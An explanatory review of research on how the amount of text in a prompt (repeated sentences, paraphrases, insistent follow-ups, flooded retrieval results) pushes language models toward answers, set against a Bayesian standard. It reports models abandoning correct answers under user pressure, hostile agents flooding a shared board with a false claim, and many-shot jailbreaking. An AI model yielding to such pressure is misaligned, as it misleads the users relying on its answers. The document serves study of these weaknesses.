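# How the volume of input steers language models, and what this shows about their reasoning

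## How a model uses its input, and what steering by volume means

A large language model is a program that predicts how a text continues, one short piece at a time, and it answers a question by predicting the answer. The prediction depends on the question and on any other text in the input, such as the conversation so far, pasted documents and search results. Enough text in favour of one conclusion can move a model to that conclusion even when the text contains little or no evidence for it.

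Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, asked Llama 3.2 Instruct 3B, a small open model from Meta, where Archduke Franz Ferdinand was assassinated. It correctly answered Sarajevo, and did so again when they reworded the question. They then argued for Belgrade in up to four scripted messages: a contradiction, a confident assertion, more insistence, and an appeal to authority. At some point the model agreed on Belgrade. When they asked again with the whole exchange still in its input, it mentioned Sarajevo but did not commit to it. In a new conversation, it confidently answered Sarajevo.

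This model is easily swayed. Of the 313 questions it answered correctly in both wordings, it gave up its correct answer on 300 under the script. The team also tested larger models through commercial services, on a separate set of questions, and these changed their answers far less often. Google's Gemma 4 31B gave up 4% of its correct answers, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B 8%, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B 22%. Phrasing also mattered in a test with single messages, where twelve alternative wordings swayed the Llama model 22 percentage points less often, on average, than the standard contradiction did.

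### Weights, context and attention

The model itself did not change as its answer went from Sarajevo to Belgrade and back. A model stores what it has learned in its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed while people use the model. What varies is the context, which is all the text the model has before it when it answers, including instructions, documents, tool results and the conversation so far. A model's prior answer is the one it gives to the same question without the added text. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, use "in-context updating" to mean a model revising its answer in response to information in the context. They stress that this ability is mostly useful, since the context may supply a fact that the weights lack or correct an outdated one.

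Context reaches the answer through attention. The model computes a score for each earlier token (a word or piece of a word), converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of what the tokens contribute. Adding text therefore leaves a smaller share of the attention for the text already there. Suppose the question has a raw weight of 4 and each copy of "The answer is Belgrade" has a raw weight of 1. One copy then gets a fifth of the attention, four copies get half, and 96 copies get 96%. More copies leave less attention for the question, but they cannot push the average past what the sentence itself contributes. A real model computes many such averages in each layer, with other processing in between, so this simplified example cannot predict which answer the model will give. *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable* (Hu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) does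 use the averaging to prove that the effect of repeating one sentence levels off in an idealised model with an unlimited context.

A model can also learn a task from its context, which is called in-context learning. If a prompt gives five English words with their French translations and then a sixth English word, the model will usually translate the sixth, although its weights have not changed. *Self-Attention as a Covariance Readout* (2026) offers a theoretical account in which attention over a long context amounts to a summary statistic, and the model loses the information about which tokens produced it. If that is roughly right, it would be unsurprising for models to be bad at detecting that ten statements are the same statement repeated.

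To build a chat model, developers first train a base model only to predict text. They then train it on example answers, and finally on human preferences. In this last stage, people compare answers, and the model shifts towards the kind they favour. Shapira and colleagues note that people tend to rate a response more highly when it affirms the user. For this reason, the last stage is usually suspected of causing factual sycophancy, in which a model adopts a user's false claim that it would otherwise reject.

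Text in the context can also come from retrieval or from the model itself. In retrieval, a system searches for documents and puts them into the context beside the question. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, imitated this by turning each question, such as "Does caffeine improve long-term memory?", into two opposite statements, searching Google for each, and extracting the most relevant paragraph from every document returned. After filtering, each question had about nine paragraphs. Many models also write out a chain of thought, the reasoning before the final answer, which then becomes part of the context for that answer.

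### Four forms of volume

Steering by volume means using the amount of text on one side to move a model's answer further than the evidence in that text warrants. Here, as in Shapira and colleagues' work, an update is warranted if the evidence available at the time supports it, whether or not the new answer turns out to be true.

The simplest form of steering by volume is repeating one sentence word for word. For instance, Hu and colleagues asked how many months Joseph Melville Broughton served as a United States senator before he died, and followed the question with the sentence "'Five' is true". They repeated such sentences up to a thousand times. The first copy might count as weak evidence for the answer, but further copies add no more evidence.

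Paraphrases and documents are harder to judge, because rewordings of a single source can look much like independent reports. Ten rewordings of one article carry no more evidence than the article itself. It would be appropriate for a model to change its answer a lot in response to ten reports by people who looked into the matter separately, since those are independent evidence.

Pressure can also build up over many turns of a conversation. A later turn carries evidence if it adds a new argument or source, but often it only repeats the objection. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) sent their models follow-up messages such as "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", which expresses disagreement but gives no reason for it.

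Length differs from the other items on the list because the added text need not favour any answer. It is included because a large amount of one-sided text is also long, and length alone has some effect. *When Irrelevant Text Matters* (2026), a study of models that handle both images and text, found that irrelevant passages flipped some answers, mainly those the model favoured by a small margin.

Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, separated several of these effects. They had six small open models from 2024 answer a question, inserted a block of text, and asked again. A plain request to double-check turned 10.3% of the correct answers into wrong ones. Six neutral reminder lines, which add length but assert nothing, raised this to 19.7%. Six copies of "The answer is X", where X was a wrong option and no speaker was given, raised it to 66.5%, and six paraphrases of that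 line had about the same effect (65.9%). These percentages may not carry over to current models, but their ordering is more informative. Added length had a small effect, and the asserted answer had a much larger one, whether or not the wording varied.

Context flooding means filling the context with a large amount of text that favours one conclusion, whether deliberately or not. *When More Becomes Less* (2026) points out that retrieval systems can do this unintentionally, because they string together passages that share a subject or a source document, which makes exact and near-exact copies likely. *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026) describes a deliberate case, in which AI agents scheduled meetings through a shared message board where hostile agents kept claiming, falsely, that one participant was travelling all week. When the researchers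 asked again with the full conversation in place, agents that had accepted the claim repeated it in 58% of their responses. The error did not depend on any one message. Deleting the single most influential message lowered the rate only to 50%, and deleting a random set of messages lowered it to 41%. Deleting an equally large set of repeated false claims, picked out by the researchers' method, lowered it to 2%.

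A single paragraph can also steer a model. Ni (2026), in *Position Matters More Than Channel*, took questions that Qwen3.5-27B otherwise almost never missed and added one paragraph that gave a wrong answer and a persuasive false argument for it. The error rate rose from 1% to 67% when the paragraph came before the question, and to 40% when it came after the answer options. A test of volume therefore has to keep the argument the same, vary the amount of text, and account for where the text is placed.

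### Three things it is not

A model can fail to use a fact because it lies in the middle of a very long context. Researchers call this "lost in the middle". It is a kind of forgetting that makes the answer worse without moving it in any particular direction. Steering by volume instead moves the answer towards whatever the added text supports, and it can happen in a short context, such as the four brief messages in the Belgrade example.

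Obeying an instruction is a separate case. A model that complies with "Say Belgrade, whatever the truth" is following an order, so its reply doesn't show how it weighs claims. But the distinction between obeying and weighing claims is not sharp. Yao and colleagues found that when a user objects and names another answer, most chat models give up firmly held answers about as often as loosely held ones. They interpret this as compliance with the user's disagreement and doubt that the models are updating on evidence.

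A model should also accept what a document says when it lacks the fact itself, as when the document reports last week's election result and the model was trained months ago. Experimenters usually exclude such cases by asking only questions the model already answers correctly. Dutta and colleagues required correct answers to two wordings of each question, and Ni required them on seven separate probes. But this filter also hides cases where the same behaviour helps. When Hu and Qu repeated the correct answer to models that had started out wrong, 63% of the wrong answers became right.

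### Measuring the push

The most common measure is the flip rate, the share of questions on which the added text changes the model's answer. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, object that it does not distinguish correcting a mistake from abandoning a correct answer. It also needs a baseline, because models change some answers even when nobody gives them a reason to. When Huang and Zhang replayed each conversation without the user's objection but with everything else the same, Claude Haiku 4.5 still changed its answer 26% of the time on some arithmetic problems.

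A flip rate also mixes how hard the text pushed with how firmly the model held its answer. De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, separate the two with log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of two answers. For a true answer *a* and a false one *b*, the margin is

S = ln P(a) − ln P(b).

The push is how much the added text lowers S, and the answer flips when the push exceeds the starting margin. In the invented example below, two models are given the same one-sided text, which divides each model's odds on Sarajevo against Belgrade by six, a push of ln 6 ≈ 1.79.

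| | P(Sarajevo) before | Margin before | P(Sarajevo) after | Margin after | Flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.80 | 1.39 | 0.40 | −0.41 | yes |
| Model B | 0.95 | 2.94 | 0.76 | 1.15 | no |

The text had equal influence on both models, even though Model A looks easily swayed on this question and Model B looks unaffected. This distinction matters for explaining robustness. Across 56 open models, De Marez and colleagues found that training a base model to follow instructions makes it more robust mainly by widening the starting margin.

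Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, proposed two scores that take in all possible answers at once. The persuasion score of a context *c* for a question *q* is the distance between the model's answer probabilities with and without that particular context (technically a Kullback–Leibler divergence, in units called nats):

ψ(c) = Σₐ P(a | c, q) · ln [ P(a | c, q) / P(a | q) ].

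A score of zero means the context changed nothing. The susceptibility score of a question is the average of ψ over the contexts that might come before it, weighted by their probability. It ranges from zero to the entropy of the answer, which measures how uncertain the answer is to begin with.

If one context in five favours Belgrade and lowers Model A's P(Sarajevo) to 0.40, while the other four raise it to 0.90, the average over contexts is 0.2 × 0.40 + 0.8 × 0.90 = 0.80. This equals the baseline, as the definition requires. The persuasion score of the Belgrade text is 0.40 × ln(0.40/0.80) + 0.60 × ln(0.60/0.20) ≈ 0.38 nats, and the score of each other text is about 0.04. The susceptibility of the question is then 0.2 × 0.38 + 0.8 × 0.04 ≈ 0.11 nats, where the maximum possible is 0.50.

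Both scores measure how much the input influences the model, but not in which direction or whether the influence was warranted. A document that rightly corrects a mistake can get the same persuasion score as thirty copies of a falsehood. The scores are also slow to compute, and *Efficiently Computing Susceptibility to Context in Language Models* (2024) offers a faster approximation.

Du and colleagues applied the scores to Pythia, an older family of research models. One Pythia model was often less susceptible on questions about real, familiar people and places than on questions about invented ones. Current systems show a similar pattern. In Huang and Zhang's tests on moral judgements, a mildly worded opposing opinion moved leading models about 40 points more on cases where a model's repeated answers had split than on cases where they had all agreed.

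### Shallow reasoning or sensitive reasoning

Views differ on whether a model is reasoning when a large volume of text changes its answer. One view is that it reasons only shallowly or not at all, because its answer depends on how often a claim appears and any reasoning it writes does not affect that answer. Another view is that the model does weigh the question and the claims, but is influenced by how they are presented. People are influenced by presentation too. Psychologists found in the 1970s that repeating a statement makes people rate it as more truthful, and few would conclude from this that people cannot reason.

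Hu and Qu's experiment gives some evidence for each side. In some cases, repeating a single wrong answer influenced the models more than adding distinct speakers who gave it, as if the models were counting lines. But when the repeated lines asserted an option "(E)" on questions that had no such option, only 15.2% of the correct answers turned wrong, fewer than after the neutral reminders. So repetition was not enough unless the repeated claim was a possible answer to the question.

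## When more text should change an answer

To say that text has moved a model too far, one needs a standard for how far it should have moved. Bayes' rule provides one, and it is simplest with odds, which compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. The rule is

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The prior odds are the odds before the evidence arrives. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing that evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Evidence that is equally probable either way has a ratio of 1 and should not change the odds.

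Suppose a claim starts at 10% and each source is right 70% of the time. A source then supports the claim with probability 0.7 if the claim is true and 0.3 if it is false, so one supporting report multiplies the odds by 7/3 and raises the claim to about 21%. Five independent supporting reports multiply the odds by (7/3)⁵ ≈ 69, which gives odds of about 7.7 to 1, or 88%. But if four of the five reports copy the other one, they would be the same whether or not the original was right. Each copy therefore multiplies the odds by 1, and the claim stays at 21%.

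Readers often do not know whether reports are independent. If the five reports are equally likely to be independent or to share one origin, the claim has about a 24% probability of being true, much closer to the 21% for a shared origin than to the 88% for independent reports. The probability of five supporting reports is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.434 if the claim is true and 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.151 if it is false, a ratio of only 2.9. Copies always agree, but five independent sources of this quality rarely do, so their agreement raises the probability of a common origin from 50% to about 95%.

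| Reports, all supporting the claim | If independent | If copies of one report | If there is an even chance of either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 21% | 21% |
| 2 | 38% | 21% | 25% |
| 3 | 59% | 21% | 26% |
| 5 | 88% | 21% | 24% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 21% | 21% |

When the reports may share an origin, the probability peaks at three reports and then falls. Ten sources that are each wrong 30% of the time would almost never all agree unless they shared an origin. The effect is weaker with more reliable sources, because their agreement is less surprising.

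### Partly dependent reports

Many real reports are neither copies nor fully independent. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, cite a formula for reports whose errors follow a normal distribution with the same variance. If the errors of any two reports have correlation ρ, then *k* reports are worth

k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, five reports are worth about 1.7 independent ones and ten are worth about 1.8. No number of them is worth more than two.

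Treating every group of related reports as a single report is therefore a mistake too. Shao and colleagues gave models six reports, three from each of two sources, and stated how reliable the reports were and how strongly those from the same source depended on each other. The researchers could then calculate the exact probability that a perfect reasoner would give. In some prompts, they also told the models to count each source once. When the reports erred independently, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed this instruction almost perfectly, which made their answers worse, typically off by about 21 percentage points. Nearly all of that error came from the instruction, which implies that their answers were almost exact without it. Claude Haiku 5.5 also did worse with the instruction when the reports were independent, but better when they were copies.

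So at least two recent models can meet the Bayesian standard when the prompt states how the reports depend on each other, but ordinary documents and conversations rarely include this information.

### Witnesses, users and experts

Ten witnesses to a car crash are close to the independent case, and ten newspapers that reprint one agency report are close to the case of pure copies. But witnesses who have never spoken to each other may all be wrong about the car's colour if they saw it under the same yellow streetlight, and a newspaper that checks the report before reprinting it adds some evidence of its own. Independence also depends on the claim. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) point out in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* that two articles can share a measurement that bears on one claim and still provide independent evidence about another.

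A user who repeats a claim five times is still one source. The repeats are evidence only if users who are right are more likely to repeat themselves than users who are wrong, and the difference is usually small. *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) notes that repeating information, or releasing it bit by bit, influences people's decisions in experiments but gives the persuader no advantage with a Bayesian. Persistence can be some evidence if the model has explained its objections in the meantime. Suppose 90% of users who are right would persist after reading the explanation, compared with 60% of users who are wrong. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, which would raise the probability of a claim from 21% to 28%. Someone who has persisted once will probably do so again, so further repeats add very little.

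A user's growing confidence is evidence for a claim if it comes from something connected to the claim, such as the user looking it up between messages, but not if the user is simply annoyed that the model disagrees. Bayes' rule also implies that the probability one holds now must equal the average of the probabilities one might hold after new evidence, weighted by how likely each outcome is. So a model is inconsistent if it can predict that the user will insist more strongly and that it will then give in, yet still disagrees now. If the model can already predict the coming messages, and they would justify agreement, it should agree now.

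A consensus of experts trained in one school is harder to judge, because people who learned from the same teachers and textbooks may share mistakes without copying each other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that language models also tend to make the same errors, especially when they come from the same developer or are individually accurate. Shared mistakes limit how much each additional expert adds, but the consensus can still deserve a lot of weight. If one such expert is right 95% of the time, that expert's opinion alone raises the probability of a claim from 10% to 68%. Three independent sources that are each right 70% of the time would raise it less. A tenth expert from the same school adds little, and an equally good expert from elsewhere would usually add more.

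### What a model can tell from bare text

Rewordings of one source are hardest to recognise when the text comes without an author, date or origin. Naphade left out web addresses and publication dates so that the models had to rely on the wording of each paragraph. Liu and colleagues prove that if the same text could have come from different origins, no method that uses only the text can always identify the right one. Four reviews of a kettle might come from four people who tested it, or from one marketing firm that wrote all four in different styles. If the text would be the same either way, even a perfect reasoner could only estimate the probability of each.

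The text can still contain clues to a common origin. Scholars trace which manuscripts were copied from which by looking for shared mistakes, and a model could do the same with five articles that misspell a name the same way. The same quotations in the same order also suggest a common origin, whereas independent witnesses usually differ on minor details. A model may also have learned in training that websites often copy product descriptions and press releases. These clues would let it roughly estimate the probability of a common origin, as in the even-chance example, and update accordingly.

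Labels help only if they are accurate. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that claims about where evidence came from changed how much weight models gave it, even when nothing in the conversation confirmed those claims. How a system divides text can also matter. Liu and colleagues gave four small open models the same 160 words from one document, in the same order, as either one record or four. Splitting the text raised the probability of the answer it supported by 10 to 33 percentage points.

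A model also seldom has information about how someone chose the documents it is given. Suppose someone who wants a claim believed collects 20 independent reports and passes on five that support it. If each report is right 70% of the time, there is a 76% chance of finding at least five supporting reports even if the claim is false. A model with information about this selection should raise the claim's probability from 10% to only about 13%. If it wrongly treated the five as the only reports collected, it would raise the probability to 88%.

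### Why a model should sometimes move

A model that never changes its answer can't be steered, but it also fails the Bayesian standard. If five independent reports raise the probability of a claim to 88% and the model still rejects it, the model will be wrong in 88% of such cases. Shapira and colleagues observed a milder form of this trade-off. When a user suggested an answer that conflicted with the model's own, Claude Opus 5 adopted it 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, the rates were 27% and 98%. On half of these questions, the model's initial answer was wrong and the suggested one was correct, so Opus 5 also kept some of its mistakes by rarely changing its answer.

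An update should be judged by the evidence because the model has no access to the correct answer when it decides. Of the claims that five independent reports raise to 88%, roughly one in nine will be false, and a model that accepts one of these has still weighed the evidence correctly. If a model accepts a true claim only because the user kept repeating it, it is right by luck. This makes flip rates harder to interpret, because some flips may be reasonable when researchers attribute a false answer to a source they describe as highly accurate.

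### How people handle repeated information

People often fall short of this standard too. In *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*, DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003) call the failure to account for possible repetition in the information one receives "persuasion bias". In their mathematical model, people in a network repeatedly share their estimates of some quantity. In the simplest version, where everyone's initial information is equally accurate, each person adopts the average of their own estimate and those they hear. This is reasonable in the first round, but after that the estimates people hear include information they have already used, and they count it again. As a result, a person's influence on the group depends on their connections as well as their accuracy.

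Brandts, Giritligil and Weber (2015), in *An experimental study of persuasion bias and social influence in networks*, tested this with groups of four. In one network, everyone listened to person 1, while only person 3 listened to person 2. Each person's initial information deserved a weight of 25%, but the model predicted weights of 38%, 7%, 19% and 36% for persons 1 to 4. Persons 3 and 4 each had two listeners, but person 4's predicted weight was higher because one of those listeners was person 1. With practice, the weights in the experiment came close to these predictions.

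Other tests of the model have had mixed results. In *Influential listeners*, Corazzini, Pavesi and colleagues (2012) found that listening to many people also increases a person's influence, but Brandts and colleagues did not find this in their own experiment on the same network. The model also predicts that people's opinions on many issues will eventually line up along a single left–right dimension. In *An indirect test of the persuasion bias*, Page (2020) found that political opinions in France were far from doing so.

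Correlation neglect means treating reports that share a source as if they were independent. It is a mistake in combining evidence, unlike the illusory truth effect, in which repetition makes a statement seem truer. The clearest evidence of it in individuals comes from *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019). Participants estimated the number of items in an imaginary container and earned more for accurate answers. Four computers, A to D, each produced an equally reliable estimate. One group saw all four estimates. The other saw A's estimate and the averages of A with B, A with C, and A with D. Participants had to show that they understood this arrangement before starting, and those who saw averages could recover B's estimate by doubling its average with A and subtracting A's estimate.

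In one task, the computers' estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0, so the second group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. Both groups had enough information to work out the best estimate, 7.75, the average of the original four numbers. Simply averaging the second group's numbers counts A too heavily and gives 9.88. The median answer was 8 in the first group and 9.1 in the second. The true number was 10, so the mistaken method came closer by chance in this task. In nine of the ten tasks, the groups' answers differed in the predicted direction by a statistically significant amount.

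Enke and Zimmermann described each answer with a number χ, which is 0 for someone who fully corrects for the overlap and 1 for someone who ignores it:

estimate = best estimate + (3/8) · χ · (A − average of B, C and D).

The median χ was 0.68 in the group that saw averages and 0.05 in the other. Most people's values were close to either 0 or 1. Tripling the payment made participants spend longer on the tasks but did not reduce the neglect. *Belief Formation Under Signal Correlation* (Hossain and Okui, 2019) also found almost complete correlation neglect, but its participants gave too little weight to combined information about what other people had done. People can therefore overcount some shared information while undervaluing other evidence from groups.

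Further experiments by Enke and Zimmermann suggest that the main difficulty is noticing the overlap and seeing how to correct for it. With only two computers and one average, correlation neglect disappeared. It returned when participants received the same two computers' estimates spread over four messages, even though the arithmetic was no harder. χ fell by about 0.25 when participants switched between overlapping and separate information and the instructions told them to pay attention to which one they had. Most of the participants who made the mistake could apparently do the calculation, but more messages made them less likely to see that they needed to.

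## Repeating one sentence and adding new examples

A prompt can add text in favor of an answer by repeating the same point or by supplying new material. By the Bayesian standard, only new material should keep moving a model's answer. Language models partly behave this way. Repeating one sentence shifts the answer only up to a limit, which is enough to flip it on some questions but not on others. Adding different examples of one pattern keeps shifting the answer, at least up to the numbers researchers have tried.

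### Why repetition levels off

Hu and colleagues asked what would happen to a model's answer if someone repeated a sentence forever. Their prompts have three parts: a question, N copies of a sentence asserting an answer, and a short closing cue such as "Answer:". They prove that as N grows, the model's internal state at the end of the cue approaches a fixed limit. The probabilities of the next word depend only on that state, so they approach a limit too.

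The proof works through the model layer by layer:

1. Every copy consists of the same tokens, so in the first layer every copy contributes the same content to the attention average.
2. The copies differ only in their distance from the cue. Most current models represent distance with rotary position encoding, which rotates a token's vector by an angle that depends on its position. As a token moves further away, its attention score rises and falls in waves, always within fixed bounds. Over many evenly spaced copies, the waves average out to a constant.
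3. The question's share of the attention shrinks towards zero, so the average approaches what the repeated sentence would contribute alone.
4. The rest of the layer turns similar inputs into similar outputs, so its result settles too. Late copies also leave the layer almost identical to each other. The next layer again receives a long run of near-copies, and the same argument applies to it and to every layer after it.

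The theorem assumes an unlimited context, bounded internal values, and rotary encoding as the only source of information about position. No real model has an unlimited context, so the theorem describes only the behavior a model tends toward as the copies accumulate.

An illustration with invented numbers shows how a limit can produce very different outcomes. Let the gap be the log-odds of the asserted answer against the model's original answer. It starts below zero, and the answer flips when it rises above zero. If *q* is the attention weight of the question, *r* the weight of one copy, and *a* the largest push the sentence can give, then

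gap = −3 + *a* · N*r* / (*q* + N*r*).

The fraction is the share of attention that goes to the copies. If, as before, the question gets four times as much weight as one copy (*r* = *q*/4), this share is N/(N + 4).

| Copies | Gap if *a* = 5 | Gap if *a* = 3.1 | Gap if *a* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3.00 | −3.00 | −3.00 |
| 1 | −2.00 | −2.38 | −2.60 |
| 6 | 0.00 | −1.14 | −1.80 |
| 20 | 1.17 | −0.42 | −1.33 |
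| 100 | 1.81 | −0.02 | −1.08 |
| 1,000 | 1.98 | 0.09 | −1.01 |
| Limit | 2.00 | 0.10 | −1.00 |

With *a* = 5, the gap reaches zero at six copies, and the next copy flips the answer. With *a* = 3.1, the gap reaches zero at 120 copies. With *a* = 2, the answer never flips, and the asserted answer's probability, counting only these two answers, rises from about 5% towards a limit of 27%. If the original answer is only slightly ahead, one copy can be enough to flip it. For example, with a starting gap of −0.5 and *a* = 5, one copy raises the gap to 0.5. Hu and colleagues give examples from real models of answers that flip almost immediately, only after many copies, or never.

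Read strictly, their proof implies that if the question's share of the attention goes to zero in every layer, the limiting state depends only on the repeated sentence and the closing cue, although they describe the limit as depending on the question. If an answer survived endless repetition in this idealised model, it would not be because the model was still using the question. At 1,000 copies the question can still matter, because attention weights grow exponentially with the scores, so one high-scoring word in the question can outweigh many copies.

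### Tests of the limit

Hu and colleagues tested six open models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights, using up to 1,000 copies. They first checked whether each layer's contribution to the gap had stopped changing. By their loosest criterion, at least 87% of layers had stopped changing at 1,000 copies in every model and on each of three question sets. By their strictest, the figure ranged from 34% to 95%. Hu and colleagues reasonably conclude that the models were levelling off, although some were still changing slightly.

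They also estimated the limit from the models' internal states and used it to predict whether repetition would change the answer. Where the original answer was right and the repeated one wrong, the predictions were correct 80% to 83% of the time on average. This result is weakened by the fact that each estimate came from the same long prompt whose answer it was meant to predict. The published accuracy and F1 scores (F1 leaves out correctly predicted negatives) also imply that, for five of the six models, nearly all the correct predictions at 1,000 copies were of one kind, presumably changes of answer. Predicting that outcome every time would have been at most six percentage points less accurate. The experiments therefore support the claim that the effect of repetition levels off better than the claim that one can tell in advance which answers will hold.

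In the illustration, each copy moves the gap in the same direction, but real models do not always behave this way. *When More Becomes Less* reports tests on 13 open models with prompts that repeat a single noun up to 30 times. When the model had to predict the word directly after the copies, the noun's probability rose and levelled off by about 20 copies. When the model had to predict a word in a new sentence after the copies, the noun's probability rose and then fell. In Qwen2.5-14B, it peaked at 22% with 3 copies and fell to 6.5% with 30. Random filler of the same length brought the probability below 0.1% in the four models tested with it, so the rise and fall came from the repeated word, not from length.

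This means that a test with only one number of copies, measured at only one place in the prompt, can be misleading about the effect of repetition. It doesn't show that a false claim has less effect after its third copy, because a bare noun isn't a claim.

The effect of repetition is limited but can still be large, particularly where the model has no firm answer of its own. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models, with 3 to 72 billion weights, two tables that disagreed about one detail of a person, building or event. These subjects were fictional, so no model could have learned the right answer in training. When each table came with a source, most models favoured government agencies and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. Repeating the information from the less credible source could reverse this preference. Repetition could therefore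 outweigh the type of source, which is a better reason to believe information because it has some bearing on whether the information is true.

### New examples keep adding up

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, studied the effect of adding a different example each time. Their prompts contained up to 128 example exchanges, followed by a new question. In the main experiments, each question asked whether a statement was something the model would say, and the example answers all fitted one persona, such as someone who believes that life has no meaning. The persona would answer "yes" to half of the statements and "no" to the other half, so a model could not match it by repeating the most common answer. The team measured how likely the model was to answer the new question as the persona would.

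They describe the result with the formula

log-odds = *b* + γN^(1−α) + *c* · *m*.

Here *b* is the log-odds of a persona-like answer before any examples, N is the number of examples, and γ is the strength of the first one. The discount α sets how quickly later examples lose strength. If α were 0, every example would add the same amount, as equally reliable independent reports do. With α between 0 and 1, each example adds less than the one before, but the total keeps growing. The last term is the effect of activation steering, in which researchers add a vector to the model's internal state to push it towards the persona. The size of that push is *m*, and *c* converts it into log-odds.

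Bigelow and colleagues give this a Bayesian interpretation, in which steering changes the prior and the examples supply evidence. They adopt the discount because earlier studies had found that the influence of context grows as a power of its length, not because it follows from Bayes' rule. Some discount would be reasonable if the examples gave overlapping information, but N^(1−α) grows without limit, unlike the formula for equally correlated reports.

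With invented values of *b* = −4, γ = 0.5 and α = 0.4, and no steering, the formula gives these probabilities:

| Examples | Log-odds | Probability of a persona-like answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.00 | 2% |
| 4 | −2.85 | 5% |
| 8 | −2.26 | 9% |
| 16 | −1.36 | 20% |
| 32 | 0.00 | 50% |
| 64 | 2.06 | 89% |
| 128 | 5.19 | 99% |

The first eight examples barely change the behaviour, while going from 16 to 64 changes it almost completely. Bigelow and colleagues describe this as a sudden switch, and the formula gives its location. Without steering, the log-odds reach zero when

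N = (−*b*/γ)^(1/(1−α)),

which is 8^(1/0.6) = 32 here. A steering push that adds 1 to the log-odds moves the switch from 32 examples to about 20, and a push of the same size in the other direction moves it to about 46.

The switch is less sudden than it looks. The log-odds change gradually, and around the switch each further example adds only about two percentage points to the probability. The curve looks steep because a given change in log-odds shifts a probability most when it is near 50%, and because researchers usually plot such results by doublings of the number of examples. Even so, someone who tried 8 examples and saw almost no effect could wrongly conclude that 64 would be harmless. Many-shot jailbreaking, an attack that uses a large number of examples to weaken a model's safety training, exploits this kind of accumulation.

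The formula closely fitted the behaviour of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Across the five personas, its predictions for held-out data had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's probabilities, and the predicted switch points correlated with the observed ones at 0.97. However, the held-out data came from steering pushes of other sizes, with the same personas and range of examples. The correlations are therefore little evidence of whether values fitted on 30 examples would predict the effect of 300, or whether values for one persona would carry over to another. The team fitted the formula to averages over many questions, so it describes the model's overall tendency and not its answer to any particular question.

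A large shift in a model's answers can be justified by what the examples show about the task and still be a poor basis for believing any claim in them. A hundred answers by someone who finds life meaningless are good evidence of how the next answer in that conversation will go, but hardly evidence that life has no meaning. In another of the team's tests, the examples switched the meanings of sentiment labels, and a model that adopts the new meanings is doing what the examples call for.

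### Copies and new material compared

The two experiments used different models, tasks and measures, so the sizes of their effects can't be compared directly. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) offers a closer comparison, using models with 1 to 12 billion weights that answered questions from documents. Adding five documents of different kinds raised the share of correct answers by 24 percentage points in the smallest model and 11 in the largest. For any given number of added documents, different ones beat exact copies by 7 to 25 points and paraphrases by 8 to 21. Copies and paraphrases had nearly the same effect.

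Different documents kept their advantage even after the removal of cases where they contained the exact words of the answer. In the remaining cases, the 8-billion-weight model still went from 42% correct to 65%. But these documents were meant to help, and the results may not carry over to material that pushes towards a falsehood. Naphade found that when every document opposed the model's prior answer, paraphrases of one document could change more answers than distinct documents did.

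Models can also respond to the number of items when the content stays the same. In the experiment where splitting one text into four records increased its influence, Liu and colleagues also measured the effect of new content. Replacing a 40-word record with a 160-word record from the same document raised the probability of the answer it supported by 3 to 30 percentage points. In seven of eight comparisons, splitting those 160 words into four records had a larger effect than adding the 120 words. For these small models, the apparent number of sources mattered at least as much as the amount of text.

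### The illusory truth effect in people and models

The illusory truth effect, in which repetition makes a statement seem more likely to be true, can arise even when nobody offers the statement as the answer to a question. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino first demonstrated it in 1977. As Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026) recount in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, college students rated 60 statements over three sessions, two weeks apart. The students rated repeated statements, both true and false, as more likely to be valid than statements that appeared only once. Psychologists usually attribute this to fluency, meaning that a familiar statement is easier to process and people take the ease as a sign of truth. Later studies found the effect even for statements that contradict what people already know.

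In *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models*, Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues (2023) looked for the same effect in GPT-3, a long-outdated OpenAI model. They compared 1,000 people with 1,000 simulated participants. Each rated 32 statements, such as "The Slateford Aqueduct has 100 arches", for truth, interest, importance or cheerfulness. Each then rated a second set of 32, half of them repeated from the first. When a statement in the middle of the six-point scale had already been rated for something other than truth, its truth rating was higher by 0.26 points in people and 0.54 in GPT-3. The GPT-3 estimate was imprecise (0.22 to 0.95), so the effect may have been no larger than in people.

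GPT-3's results matched people's in two other ways. Earlier exposure did not raise ratings of interest, importance or cheerfulness, and it did not raise truth ratings if the first rating had also been about truth. But GPT-3 kept no memory between the two rounds, so the researchers copied its first ratings into the second prompt. Because the model had the statements in its context while people had to remember them, the similar results don't show a similar cause.

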